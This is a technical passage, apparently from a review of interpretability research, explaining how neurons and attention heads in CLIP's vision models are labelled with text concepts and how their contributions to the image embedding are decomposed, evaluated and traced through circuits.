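If an image certainly belongs, the bracket equals p(t | x), as in WPMI. If it certainly doesn't, the bracket is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the image has no effect. Oikarinen and Weng set the probability of belonging by rank, from 0.998 for the top image down to 0.97 for the hundredth, and used zero for the rest. They multiplied CLIP's scores by 10 before the softmax and set λ to 1.

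In the example, let the terrier have a probability of 0.998, the poodle 0.97 and the other two images zero. For either dog picture, the softmax gives "dog" a probability of e³ / (e³ + e²), or 0.731, and "leash" 0.269. The brackets for "dog" are then

- terrier: 1 + 0.998 × (0.731 − 1) = 0.732
- poodle: 1 + 0.97 × (0.731 − 1) = 0.739

Adding their logarithms is the same as multiplying them, which gives 0.541. The same calculation for "leash" gives 0.079.

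The second term needs other neurons. Suppose that the layer has just one more, which responds to the street and the soup. For that neuron the products are 0.483 for "dog" and 0.103 for "leash". The averages over the two neurons are 0.512 and 0.091, so the final scores for the first neuron are

- "dog": log(0.541 / 0.512) = 0.055
- "leash": log(0.079 / 0.091) = −0.14

The first neuron gets the label "dog". Real scores come from 100 images and thousands of concepts, but the calculation is the same.

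Oikarinen and Weng compared the functions using the test mentioned earlier, on the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet ResNet-50. The concept set is the class names in the first two columns below and the 20,000 common words in the third, where the scores come from the text model mpnet.

| Similarity function | Correct, ImageNet probe images | Correct, CIFAR-100 probe images | Similarity to true name, ImageNet probe images |
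|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 15.9% | 8.5% | 0.28 |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 36.3% | 0.49 |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 23.8% | 0.53 |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 46.2% | 0.53 |

The researchers chose the settings for at least WPMI based on results on these same neurons, so its figures may make it look slightly better than it is. This can't explain why cosine similarity does so much worse.

### Choosing the words and the images

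The user of CLIP-Dissect chooses the concept set and the probe images, and both affect the labels. The next table covers the same output neurons and again uses mpnet.

| Method | Concept set | Probe images | Similarity to true name |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 common words | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 10,000 common words | ImageNet | 0.47 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | ImageNet | 0.53 |
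| CLIP-Dissect | the 1,000 class names | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | Broden | 0.39 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | CIFAR-100 | 0.37 |
| Network Dissection | Broden's labels | Broden | 0.30 |
| MILAN | none, writes its own text | ImageNet | 0.28 |

The jump from 0.53 to 0.97 shows how much the result depends on having the right phrase in the list. Nobody knows the right phrase for a hidden neuron in advance, so the 0.97 is weak evidence of how well the method labels hidden neurons. Output neurons are also an easy case because training makes each of them respond to one named class.

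Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because Broden lacks ImageNet's class names. A fairer test used a scene classifier, with Broden's images and label names for both methods. Of the 267 output neurons whose class names are in Broden, CLIP-Dissect named 58% correctly and Network Dissection 44%, even though only Network Dissection used Broden's pixel labels.

The probe images don't have to include the thing a neuron detects. Using probe images from CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs or birds, CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Apparently, whatever in a dolphin picture slightly activates a heron neuron also raises CLIP's score for "heron". However, someone who checked these labels against the top images would think they were wrong.

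Oikarinen and Weng had two people look at the ten images that most activated each of 500 randomly chosen hidden neurons and say whether the label matched. The answers averaged 0.655, with "yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. They read this as a good match for 65.5% of neurons, although many "maybe" answers could produce the same figure. The average was about 0.8 in the first layer of both networks and as low as 0.41 in a middle layer.

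Crowd workers in a larger study rated the labels 3.57 out of 5 and randomly chosen words 2.61. People evidently accept many labels unrelated to the neuron. Both studies used only the top images. When the researchers included lower-ranked images, the labels usually suited the top 0.1%, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to them.

### Where the labels go wrong

CLIP-Dissect always returns the best available concept, even if none is good. In the worked example, the neuron that responds to the street and the soup would get the label "leash" with a score of 0.13, which is higher than the first neuron's score for its correct label. Oikarinen and Weng suggest treating neurons with scores of 0.16 or less as uninterpretable, which leaves 77.8% of the neurons in their ResNet-50. Labels above the cut-off had an average rating of 0.75 and those below it 0.53, so the cut-off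 also removes many reasonable labels.

CLIP may also lack knowledge of the images' subject. Oikarinen and Weng give astronomical images as an example. Extending the concept set doesn't help in such cases, but replacing CLIP with a specialised model can. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) uses a model trained on mammograms (breast X-rays) and keeps the rest of the method nearly unchanged.

CLIP-Dissect's labels for neurons in early layers are often too high-level. A neuron that seems to detect stripes was labelled "zebra", and one that seems to detect blue was labelled "underwater" (human annotators made that mistake too). CLIP scores the picture as a whole, and CLIP-Dissect averages away the location of the activation, so it cannot isolate the stripes as the part that matters. It did especially badly on a neuron for white backgrounds, because CLIP's scores mostly reflect the foreground object. Network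 Dissection uses locations and labels colours and textures well.

A polysemantic neuron also gets a single label. Suppose half of its top images show cats and half show cars. "Cat" might have a probability of 0.5 on the cats and 0.01 on the cars, and a vague word 0.1 on both. WPMI multiplies these probabilities, so for one cat and one car, "cat" gets 0.005 and the vague word gets 0.01. The vague word therefore scores higher, leaving aside WPMI's second term. SoftWPMI reduces this effect because it treats no image as certain to be among the neuron's top images, but it still assigns only one concept.

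The errors that come from CLIP's own associations, described earlier, are harder to notice. A neuron for spiderwebs may get the label "spider", and the top images will probably contain enough spiders to make the label look right. Checking the label with CLIP would repeat the mistake. In later work, Oikarinen and Weng therefore recommend using one model to produce labels and another to test them.

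### Several concepts for one neuron

That later work, Linear Explanations, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, in response to the finding that weaker activations account for most of a neuron's effect. For the neuron mentioned earlier that responds to snow and dog-like animals, the explanation begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

The method starts from a matrix like CLIP-Dissect's but uses SigLIP, whose sigmoid loss treats each concept separately. With CLIP's softmax, a high probability for "dog" lowers the probability of "lawn" even if the picture shows both. Oikarinen and Weng use labelled photographs to adjust SigLIP's scores so that they behave like probabilities. They then fit a regression that predicts the neuron's activation on all the images from these scores, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. A final search adds one concept at a time, up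 to ten, and stops when another would hardly improve the prediction.

They scored an explanation by how well its predictions correlate with the neuron's real activations on new images. For the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.38 with an average of about five concepts per neuron, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, later tested a version limited to one concept per neuron, which scored 0.24, so most of the gain on this network came from allowing more concepts. On a vision transformer, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.18, the one-concept version 0.30, and the version with about two concepts per neuron 0.35, so choosing a better single concept accounted for most of the gain there.

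### Agents that make their own test images

All of these methods use a fixed collection of images, so when two things always appear together in it, they can't show which one a neuron responds to. Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, use a language model to run experiments instead. Their system, MAIA, is based on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It can retrieve the 15 ImageNet images that most activate a neuron, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's activation on each. It writes short programs that combine these tools and uses the results to revise its hypothesis until it reaches a final label.

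To examine one neuron, MAIA generated pictures of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to test whether a bow tie alone would activate the neuron. In another experiment, it added antelope horns to a picture of a horse. Shaham and colleagues compared the labels by generating pictures that should activate the neuron if a label is right. MAIA did better than MILAN on all three networks tested, including CLIP's ResNet-50, and was often about as good as human experts using the same tools. It still needed supervision because it was prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from a few images.

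Experiments are also expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues ran MAIA with the newer GPT-4o and paid about $65 for 100 neurons of a ResNet-50. At that rate, all 2,048 neurons in the layer would cost around $1,300. *AnyBottle* (2026) suggests using MAIA only after another method has reduced thousands of candidates to a few.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper system of this kind. It starts with a list of ten ImageNet class names, five whose images activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the list with its scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model tries to summarise the three best concepts in a more general one, and the highest-scoring concept becomes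 the label. For one neuron, the concept changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". About a quarter of the concepts LINE found were missing from predefined vocabularies.

### A map of all the neurons

Someone who wants to know whether a network has learned about rulers in medical photographs can search its neurons for "ruler" instead of labelling every one. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, made this possible by giving each neuron a position in CLIP's joint space. They take about 30 images that strongly activate the neuron, crop them to the parts that matter for the activation, and average the crops' CLIP embeddings. To search, they embed a phrase and rank the neurons by cosine similarity, after subtracting each neuron's similarity to an empty phrase. They can also label a neuron with the nearest concept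 from a list, or leave it unlabelled if no concept is near enough.

The map can also be used to compare two networks. One matches each neuron in the first network to the most similar neuron in the second, then averages the similarities. The result depends on which network comes first. If a small network has only dog neurons and a large one has dog and car neurons, all the small network's neurons have good matches in the large one, but the large network's car neurons have none in the small one.

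Cropping should reduce the problem with backgrounds, but the average for a neuron that responds to both cats and cars still lies somewhere between the two and may be near neither. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) instead sorts a neuron's responses into clusters and averages each cluster separately. It then checks whether one phrase fits each cluster clearly better than the next-best phrase.

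Averaging also can't remove something that appears in most of the top images. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, show this with a neuron for cartons that may get the label "cat" because cats like to sit in cartons. For each top image, they find the most similar picture on which the neuron's activation is below average, such as a cat without a carton. They then subtract what the two embeddings share:

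$$v=\phi^{+}-\gamma\,(\phi^{+}\cdot\phi^{-})\,\phi^{-}$$

Here φ⁺ is the embedding of the top image, φ⁻ is that of the similar picture, and γ sets how much to subtract. Suppose "carton" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1), so that a cat in a carton is (0.6, 0.8) and the cat alone is (0, 1). With γ = 1, the result is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), which leaves only the carton. γ is adjustable because real embeddings of the two concepts overlap, so subtracting everything can also remove part of the right answer. Bouanani and colleagues report more accurate and more specific labels, including for neurons in a network that classifies skin lesions.

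### Which method gives the best labels

Most papers report that their own method performs best, but they use different tests. In the most useful comparison so far, Oikarinen and colleagues took 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers and had crowd workers mark which of 90 images contained the concept in each label. They scored each label by the correlation between the workers' answers and the neuron's activations, correcting for how they had selected the images. Besides the methods above, they tested INVERT, which chooses among existing class labels, and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), which captions the top images and has a language model summarise the captions.

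| Method | ResNet-50, human ratings | Vision transformer, human ratings | Average, including ratings combined with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| DnD | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The last column also includes versions of the scores that use SigLIP's output for each image to help correct the workers' mistakes. This could favour Linear Explanations, which uses SigLIP to choose its labels, but that method also comes first on human ratings alone. CLIP-Dissect's second place is less secure, since DnD does slightly better on the ResNet.

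Oikarinen and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the methods with language models didn't do better. They suggest that these methods concentrate on the top images, which makes their labels too specific, and that the labels vary more in quality from neuron to neuron. The comparison used GPT-4o for MAIA and Llama 3.1 8B for DnD. Both models are now far behind the best, so agents may do better today. All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.19 means a label accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

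LINE appeared after this study and has the best published results on *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark that tests a neuron's label by generating pictures of it and comparing their activations with those of random pictures. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a picture of LINE's label activated the neuron more than a random picture did 97% of the time, compared with 87% for CLIP-Dissect, 88% for INVERT and 85% for DnD. For a vision transformer, LINE scored 94% and the next best method 79%.

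However, LINE chooses its label by how strongly generated pictures activate the neuron, which is almost exactly what the benchmark measures. Zaigrajew and colleagues also calculated correlations on images using SigLIP's scores, and LINE's advantage was smaller. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.08 for LINE, 0.07 for DnD and 0.03 for CLIP-Dissect. DnD scored higher than LINE on both networks trained to recognise scenes. Zaigrajew and colleagues didn't test Linear Explanations, so it's unclear whether LINE is better than the method that won the human study.

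## Tracing what each attention head and neuron adds to CLIP's output

CLIP-Dissect, MAIA and the other methods for labelling neurons start from activations, so their labels describe which pictures activate a neuron. Another approach is to follow a component's output through the rest of the network to the image embedding and compare its effect there with text. The two approaches can give different labels. For example, a hypothetical neuron might respond to dogs but push the embedding towards "a walk in the park". Ranking pictures by activation is also awkward for an attention head, because its output for each picture is a vector rather than a single number.

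### Writing the embedding as a sum

As described earlier, every layer of a vision transformer adds to the class token's vector, and a linear projection turns the final vector into the image embedding. Let z⁰ be the class token's starting vector, aˡ and mˡ what the attention part and the MLP of layer *l* add to it, and P the matrix of the final projection. Since P is linear, one can apply it to each addition separately, which gives the image embedding E as a sum:

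$$E(I)=Pz^{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}Pa^{l}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}Pm^{l}$$

The attention terms can be split further. Each head gives every token *i* a weight α, multiplies the token's vector by a fixed matrix W and adds up the results, so

$$Pa^{l}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

Token 0 is the class token, and the others are image patches. Each c is what one head in one layer adds to the embedding from one token. Summing c over all tokens gives that head's contribution to the embedding, and summing it over all heads and layers gives a token's contribution.

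All these terms are vectors in the joint space, so the dot product of a text embedding with their sum equals the sum of its dot products with each term. If one head's term has a dot product of 0.05 with the embedding of "a dog" and the other terms' dot products add up to 0.20, the head contributes a fifth of the 0.25 total. CLIP's score also divides by the length of the image embedding, but this length is the same for every caption, so it doesn't affect which caption scores highest.

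Just before the projection, many CLIP models also apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Gandelsman and colleagues run the picture through the model, record both numbers and treat them as constants. The sum is then exact for that picture, but subtracting a term from it doesn't give exactly what the model would output without that term, because the standard deviation would change too.

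The terms also measure only direct effects. What an early layer adds changes the input to later layers, and any resulting change in their outputs appears in their terms, not the early layer's.

### Most of the direct effect comes from a few attention layers

To find out which terms in the sum matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their averages over ImageNet's validation images (mean-ablation) and measured zero-shot accuracy. They used OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP. Mean-ablating the direct effects of all the MLPs at once lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14 and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H/14. Mean-ablating the attention terms of all but the last four layers also made little difference, but accuracy collapsed when they ablated the last four as well.

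In ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, this leaves 64 of the 384 heads to explain. The other layers may still be essential, because this kind of ablation changes only the final sum. The late heads still receive all the outputs of the MLPs and early heads.

### TextSpan

A head's contribution varies from picture to picture, and TextSpan, the labelling algorithm from the same paper, looks for descriptions that account for this variation. It resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, except that every direction has to come from a phrase. The algorithm needs the head's contributions for many pictures and a pool of descriptions embedded by CLIP's text encoder. It first projects the descriptions onto the space that the head's contributions span, since a head can't write outside that space. It then goes through these steps:

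1. Take the dot product of every description with every contribution.
2. For each description, calculate the variance of its dot products over the pictures. Choose the description with the highest variance.
3. Remove the chosen direction from every contribution. If r is the chosen description's vector, a contribution c becomes c − (c·r / r·r) r.
4. Remove the same direction from every description in the pool.
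5. Start again from step 1 with what is left, until the list has the desired length.

Suppose a head contributes (3, 1) for a red striped shirt, (3, −1) for a plain red one, (−3, 1) for a blue striped one and (−3, −1) for a plain blue one. With an invented pool of three descriptions, the first two rounds look like this:

| Description | Vector | Variance, round 1 | What is left of the vector | Variance, round 2 |
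|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a red picture" | (1, 0) | 9.00 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "an orange picture" | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| "a striped picture" | (0, 1) | 1.00 | (0, 1) | 1.00 |

TextSpan chooses "a red picture" first. "An orange picture" has the second-highest variance, but most of that comes from its overlap with "red", so TextSpan chooses "a striped picture" second.

The example also shows how the greedy choice can mislead. If the pool had no sentence about stripes, the second choice would be "an orange picture", because the part of its vector left after the first choice is removed points exactly along the stripe direction. Each later description stands only for the part of its vector that remains after the earlier choices are removed, and that part may have little to do with the description's meaning. The variance also ignores sign, so a head can get the description "a red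 picture" because it pushes many pictures away from red.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) identifies TextSpan as a lightly modified version of simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an established signal-processing method for approximating many signals with one small set of vectors. Like other methods of this family, TextSpan isn't guaranteed to find the best possible set.

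Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to the 64 late heads of ViT-L/14 with a pool of 3,498 sentences, most of them general image descriptions written by ChatGPT. To test the result, they projected each head's contribution onto the descriptions TextSpan had chosen for it and replaced all the other terms in the embedding with averages. With 60 descriptions per head, the model scored 72.8% on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% originally.

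That figure is less impressive than it looks because each head in this model can write in only 64 dimensions, so 60 independent vectors of any kind would cover nearly all of them. The better evidence is that the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every list length the researchers tried, from 10 to 60.

### Heads with a clear role and heads without one

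The first descriptions for some heads clearly belong together:

| Head in ViT-L/14 | Among its first descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | location |
| Layer 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" | colour |
| Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3" | counting |
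| Layer 22, head 8 | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" | letters |
| Layer 21, head 3 | "Precise timekeeping mechanism", "An image of Andorra" | none |

The roles of the clearer heads also show up in searches for similar pictures. When Gandelsman and colleagues compared pictures using only a colour head's contributions, a picture of black-and-white objects retrieved other pictures of black-and-white objects. A counting head retrieved pictures with the same number of objects as the original. Removing the location heads made a bird classifier rely less on backgrounds.

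The share of heads with a clear role varies between models. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six models and had ChatGPT name the property that each head's descriptions share. They then checked the names by hand and counted a head as having a clear role if at least three of its descriptions fitted the name. In ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, the model in the table above, 36 of 64 heads (0.562) met this standard. In OpenAI's own ViT-L/14, 29 of 64 did (0.453). In the two small OpenCLIP models, only seven and eight of 48 did (0.145 and 0.166).

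Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three reasons why a head's role may be unclear. The head may have no coherent role, the pool may not describe its role, or it may only make sense together with other heads. The second reason is plausible because of how they built the pool. When they noticed a pattern in the first results, such as colours or letters, they asked ChatGPT for more sentences of that kind. A colour head's list can therefore consist entirely of colours, but if the pool has only one or two sentences about a head's property, that head's list will look incoherent.

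Two 2026 studies found specialised heads without TextSpan. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) used no images. It applied singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix W into 64 pairs of directions. For each pair, the head multiplies the amount of the first direction in a token by a fixed number and writes the result along the second direction. The paper then expressed each second direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts.

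For the same ViT-L/14, the results often agree with TextSpan's. For head 7 in layer 22, TextSpan's descriptions are about the four seasons, and the phrases for the strongest direction include "late december" and "barren trees in winter". For head 4 in layer 20, TextSpan's descriptions are about pairs, trios and groups of people, and the phrases for the strongest direction include "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos". The location head in the table has a direction for the beaches of southern California. This agreement is good evidence that the descriptions of these heads are right, since the weights don't depend on a choice of probe images. The evidence isn't fully independent, because both methods take their words from CLIP's text encoder.

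The phrases make the directions look more coherent than they are. When the algorithm picks the next phrase for a direction, it gives a bonus to phrases similar to those already picked. Without the bonus, the sums reproduced the directions more accurately, but the phrases were less coherent. A coherent list is therefore weak evidence that a direction has only one meaning. Even sums of 50 phrases did not fully reproduce every direction.

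In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that process written words in pictures. For every head in the last fifth of the layers, they trained a separate encoder to represent the head's output with a small number of active features. They used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures that activate each feature are, and they measured how much of the activation comes from patches with written words. In five models of different sizes, heads whose features responded to dissimilar pictures also tended to rely on patches with words. When the researchers blocked the class token's attention to the patches in these heads, misleading words in a picture caused fewer errors. Many heads fell between the two extremes, and the researchers did not assign them to either group.

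### Why neurons need a different method

A neuron in an MLP multiplies a fixed vector w by its activation and adds the result to the token it is processing. Its direct effect on the output is negligible, and removing it reveals little because other neurons compensate.

In their 2024 paper on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues replace a neuron's activation with its average and measure how the embedding changes. They call this change the indirect effect because it includes everything that later layers do in response. Later layers can compensate for the altered activation, which researchers had already described in language models as "self-repair".

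The second-order effect includes only the route from the neuron through one later attention head to the output. For neuron n in layer *l*, it is

$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{N}p_i(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\Big)\,P\,W^{l',h}w_n$$

Here p_i is the neuron's activation at token i, and a_i is the weight that the later head gives this token when it updates the class token. If the neuron has an activation of 2 on one patch and zero elsewhere, and a head gives that patch a weight of 0.3, the bracketed term is 0.6. If the weight is zero, the neuron contributes nothing through that head. The part after the bracket is a fixed vector for each later head, so the image affects only how much of each vector the neuron contributes.

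Gandelsman and colleagues calculated these effects for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers. Neurons in layers 8 to 10 had the largest second-order effects, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. For layer 9, they compared the two ways of measuring a neuron's influence:

| Type of effect | ImageNet accuracy after averaging it out | Variance explained by the first component |
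|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Removing only the second-order effects lowers accuracy more than removing all the indirect effects, because later layers can compensate when the indirect effects are removed. The researchers remove the second-order effects by changing terms in the finished sum, when no layer can compensate. The 29.6% therefore measures how much the intact model relies on this route, and doesn't predict what would happen if the neurons were switched off.

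The earlier figure of under 2% of pictures per neuron comes from tests that replaced neurons' second-order effects with their average on only some pictures. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers did this for all pictures except those where a neuron's effect was large, but it dropped considerably when they did it only for the 100 pictures where the effect was largest.

The last column of the table shows how much of the variance the first principal component explains. This component is the single direction that captures more of the variation in a neuron's effect between pictures than any other. It explains 48.2% of the variance for second-order effects, much more than for indirect effects, but still less than half. Replacing every neuron's effect with its first component made almost no difference to ImageNet accuracy, so the missing variance evidently matters little for telling those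 1,000 classes apart. It might matter more for properties that ImageNet doesn't test.

### Writing a neuron's direction as a sum of words

The direction r lies in the joint space, so it can be approximated by a weighted sum of text embeddings. Gandelsman and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit, which chooses one word at a time. Each step adds the word whose embedding best matches the remaining part of r, recalculates the weights of all the words chosen so far, and subtracts the new sum from r to get the remainder for the next step.

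In an invented two-dimensional example, r is (0.8, 0.6), "yacht" is (1, 0) and "car" is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product with r is 0.80 for "yacht" and 0.96 for "car", so the algorithm starts with 0.96 × car. This leaves a remainder of (0.224, −0.168), so the algorithm adds "yacht" and recalculates both coefficients. The result is 0.75 × car + 0.35 × yacht, which equals r.

The real neurons give sums like these, with words from a list of the 30,000 most common in English:

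| Neuron in layer 9 | Words with the largest weights |
|---|---|
| 4 | + snowy, + frost, + closings, + advent |
| 2137 | + refreshments, + gelatin, + sour, + cosmopolitan |
| 2914 | + motorhome, + yacht, + cirrus, + cabriolet |
| 974 | + runners, + races, − dolphin, + expiration |

Neuron 4 seems to be about winter weather, including the closings it causes. Neuron 2914 pushes the embedding towards both boats and cars, and the pictures on which it has the largest effect show both. Describing the neuron with a sum instead of a single label makes it possible to include both.

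The minus sign before "dolphin" means only that subtracting this embedding improves the approximation. Like a negative similarity score, it isn't evidence that the neuron detects the absence of dolphins.

The sums are also much longer than they appear in the table. Accuracy came close to the original only with 128 words per neuron, in a joint space of 512 dimensions. Four words give an impression of the direction but leave most of it out. A sum can even hide that a neuron has two roles. If the list in the example had contained "vehicle" at (0.8, 0.6), the algorithm would have chosen that one word and stopped.

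### Neurons and heads together in CLIP's ResNets

The final embedding of a CLIP ResNet isn't a sum over all its layers, but it is a sum from the last convolutional layer onwards. Bu and Gandelsman split that last part by neuron and by head of the attention pooling layer:

$$E(I)=\sum_{n}\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_{i}a_i^{h}(I)\,z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\,v_{n,h}$$

The bracket contains the neuron's value z at each location, multiplied by the weight the head gives that location. The vector v is fixed for each pair of a neuron and a head.

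They replaced the contributions in OpenAI's RN50x16 with simplified versions that use a few directions. With one direction per pair, ImageNet accuracy stayed at the original model's 70.7%. With one direction per neuron, it fell to 66.9%, and with four per neuron it was 70.0%.

The result for pairs follows from the formula, in which a pair's contribution is always a multiple of the same vector. Pairs also have an advantage in this comparison because the layer has 48 heads, which gives each neuron 48 directions. The result for neurons is more informative because it means that different heads turn the same neuron's activation into different changes to the embedding, so one label doesn't fully describe what the neuron adds.

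Most pairs contribute little. Keeping the most important 20% and averaging out the rest lowered accuracy by only about five points. Keeping 10% of pairs gave nearly 38 points higher accuracy than keeping 10% of whole neurons.

Some pairs seem to represent a narrower version of their neuron's subject. Neuron 624 has its largest effects on pictures of butterflies, and its pair with head 21 has its largest effects on pictures of clothing with butterflies. But the pair's direction is much closer to the text "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing", and its sum of words contains nothing about clothes. The head's attention probably makes the pair specific, so that it adds "butterfly" to the embedding mostly when the butterfly is on clothing. Detecting this requires looking at the pictures as well as comparing the direction with text.

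Some pairs are still polysemantic. To compare pairs with neurons, Bu and Gandelsman measured how spread out the CLIP embeddings of each pair's top ten pictures are, and found many more tight groups among pairs than among neurons. However, they compared raw counts, and there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons.

### Do the contributions come from the right places?

If the terms for single patches are correct, the patches that contribute most to the match with "a dog" should show the dog. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on 4,276 ImageNet pictures in which people had marked the main object. They calculated the dot product of each patch's contribution with the class name, subtracted the average over all class names, and counted patches above a threshold as part of the object.

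The 2024 paper repeated the test with ViT-B/32 and added a version based on neurons. This version averages the activation maps of the 200 neurons whose directions best match the class name, whether positively or negatively.

| Method | Pixels correct | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, based on gradients | 67.3% | 39.3% |
| Raw attention | 69.6% | 49.8% |
| Contributions of patches | 76.5% | 58.1% |
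| Activations of matching neurons | 78.1% | 59.0% |

Both decompositions were better than the older methods at showing which parts of a picture matter. This wasn't guaranteed, because a patch's vector in a late layer also contains information that earlier heads moved there from elsewhere. Evidently the vector still contains enough information about the patch itself for the decompositions to work.

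The test is weaker evidence that the labels are right. Most of these pictures have one prominent object, and the raw attention map gets 69.6% of the pixels right without using the class name. The maps also add up many heads or neurons, so errors in single labels can cancel out. Gandelsman and colleagues show maps for single heads, but these are a few selected examples. In one, from a location head, the patches with the Eiffel Tower contribute most to "Photo taken in Paris, France".

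Images with many kinds of objects are a harder test because the method has to tell the classes apart. On the PASCAL Context dataset, Bu and Gandelsman combined the activation maps of neurons with the contribution maps of heads and reached a mean intersection over union of 26.2%. Neuron maps alone scored 16.5% and head maps alone 24.7%. An earlier method, MaskCLIP, scored 22.8% on the same ResNet. The best method for CLIP's vision transformers, which changes how attention works, scored 40.1%.

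Reaching 26.2% required the 20,000 best-matching pairs for each class. With 100 pairs, the score was 20.0%. If each pair's direction were a reliable label for what the pair detects, a small number of pairs should be enough. The contributions seem to be in roughly the right places overall, but the result doesn't support trusting the label of any one pair.

### Circuits and the routes that the sum leaves out

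The second-order formula treats the attention weights as fixed. A neuron can also change the attention weights of later heads and the activations of other neurons, but Gandelsman and colleagues left out both effects. Two 2026 studies include more of these effects by looking for circuits, which are small parts of a network that are enough to produce a certain behaviour.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, treat every attention head and MLP layer as a point and every path from one point to a later one as a connection. For each ImageNet class, they took 128 pictures and a second version of each in which software had removed the object and filled in the background. They then went through the connections one by one, replacing the signal from the original picture with the signal from the edited version. If the score for the right class hardly changed, they dropped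 the connection from the circuit.

In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, the remaining circuits were about ten times smaller than equally accurate ones from a faster, gradient-based method. Similar classes share connections. For example, the circuits for two breeds of corgi overlap more with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, and the revolver circuit is closest to those for rifles. This test measures accuracy only on pictures of the target class, so a circuit that favoured "corgi" for every picture would also do well. But when the researchers merged the circuits of two classes, the model could still distinguish the two classes.

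Repeating the search for the same class with other pictures gave a somewhat different circuit each time. Of the connections found in either of two such circuits, only 60% to 80% were in both. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, which would fit the compensation between neurons. If two connections carry the same information, the search can drop whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. The model may therefore normally use a connection that is missing from a circuit.

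Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, asked how CLIP recognises something that has no appearance, such as anger. They collected icons for abstract words. For each MLP layer of a ViT-B/32, they trained a transcoder, which is a network that imitates the layer using a long list of learned features. They then traced the score for the right word back to the features that had contributed to it. Many routes began with colours and simple shapes and passed through features for objects. The icon for "angry", for example, shows a face and fire. The route for pictures of written words was separate and went from simple shapes to features for text.

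To test whether these routes matter, Ding and colleagues added noise to the features on the strongest ones. When they added enough noise to routes that carried half of the traced contribution, the probability of the right word fell to about a seventh of its original value. The same noise on randomly chosen features had almost no effect. People also judged 74.6% of the links between an object and an abstract word to be meaningful, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired objects with the wrong words.

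They also report that most of the traced contribution lies in the early and middle layers. This is consistent with the finding that the last attention layers have most of the direct effect, because tracing backwards also credits the features that fed into those layers. The method may account for part of the result because it counts the same contribution again at every earlier step, so early features can accumulate credit from everything that follows them.

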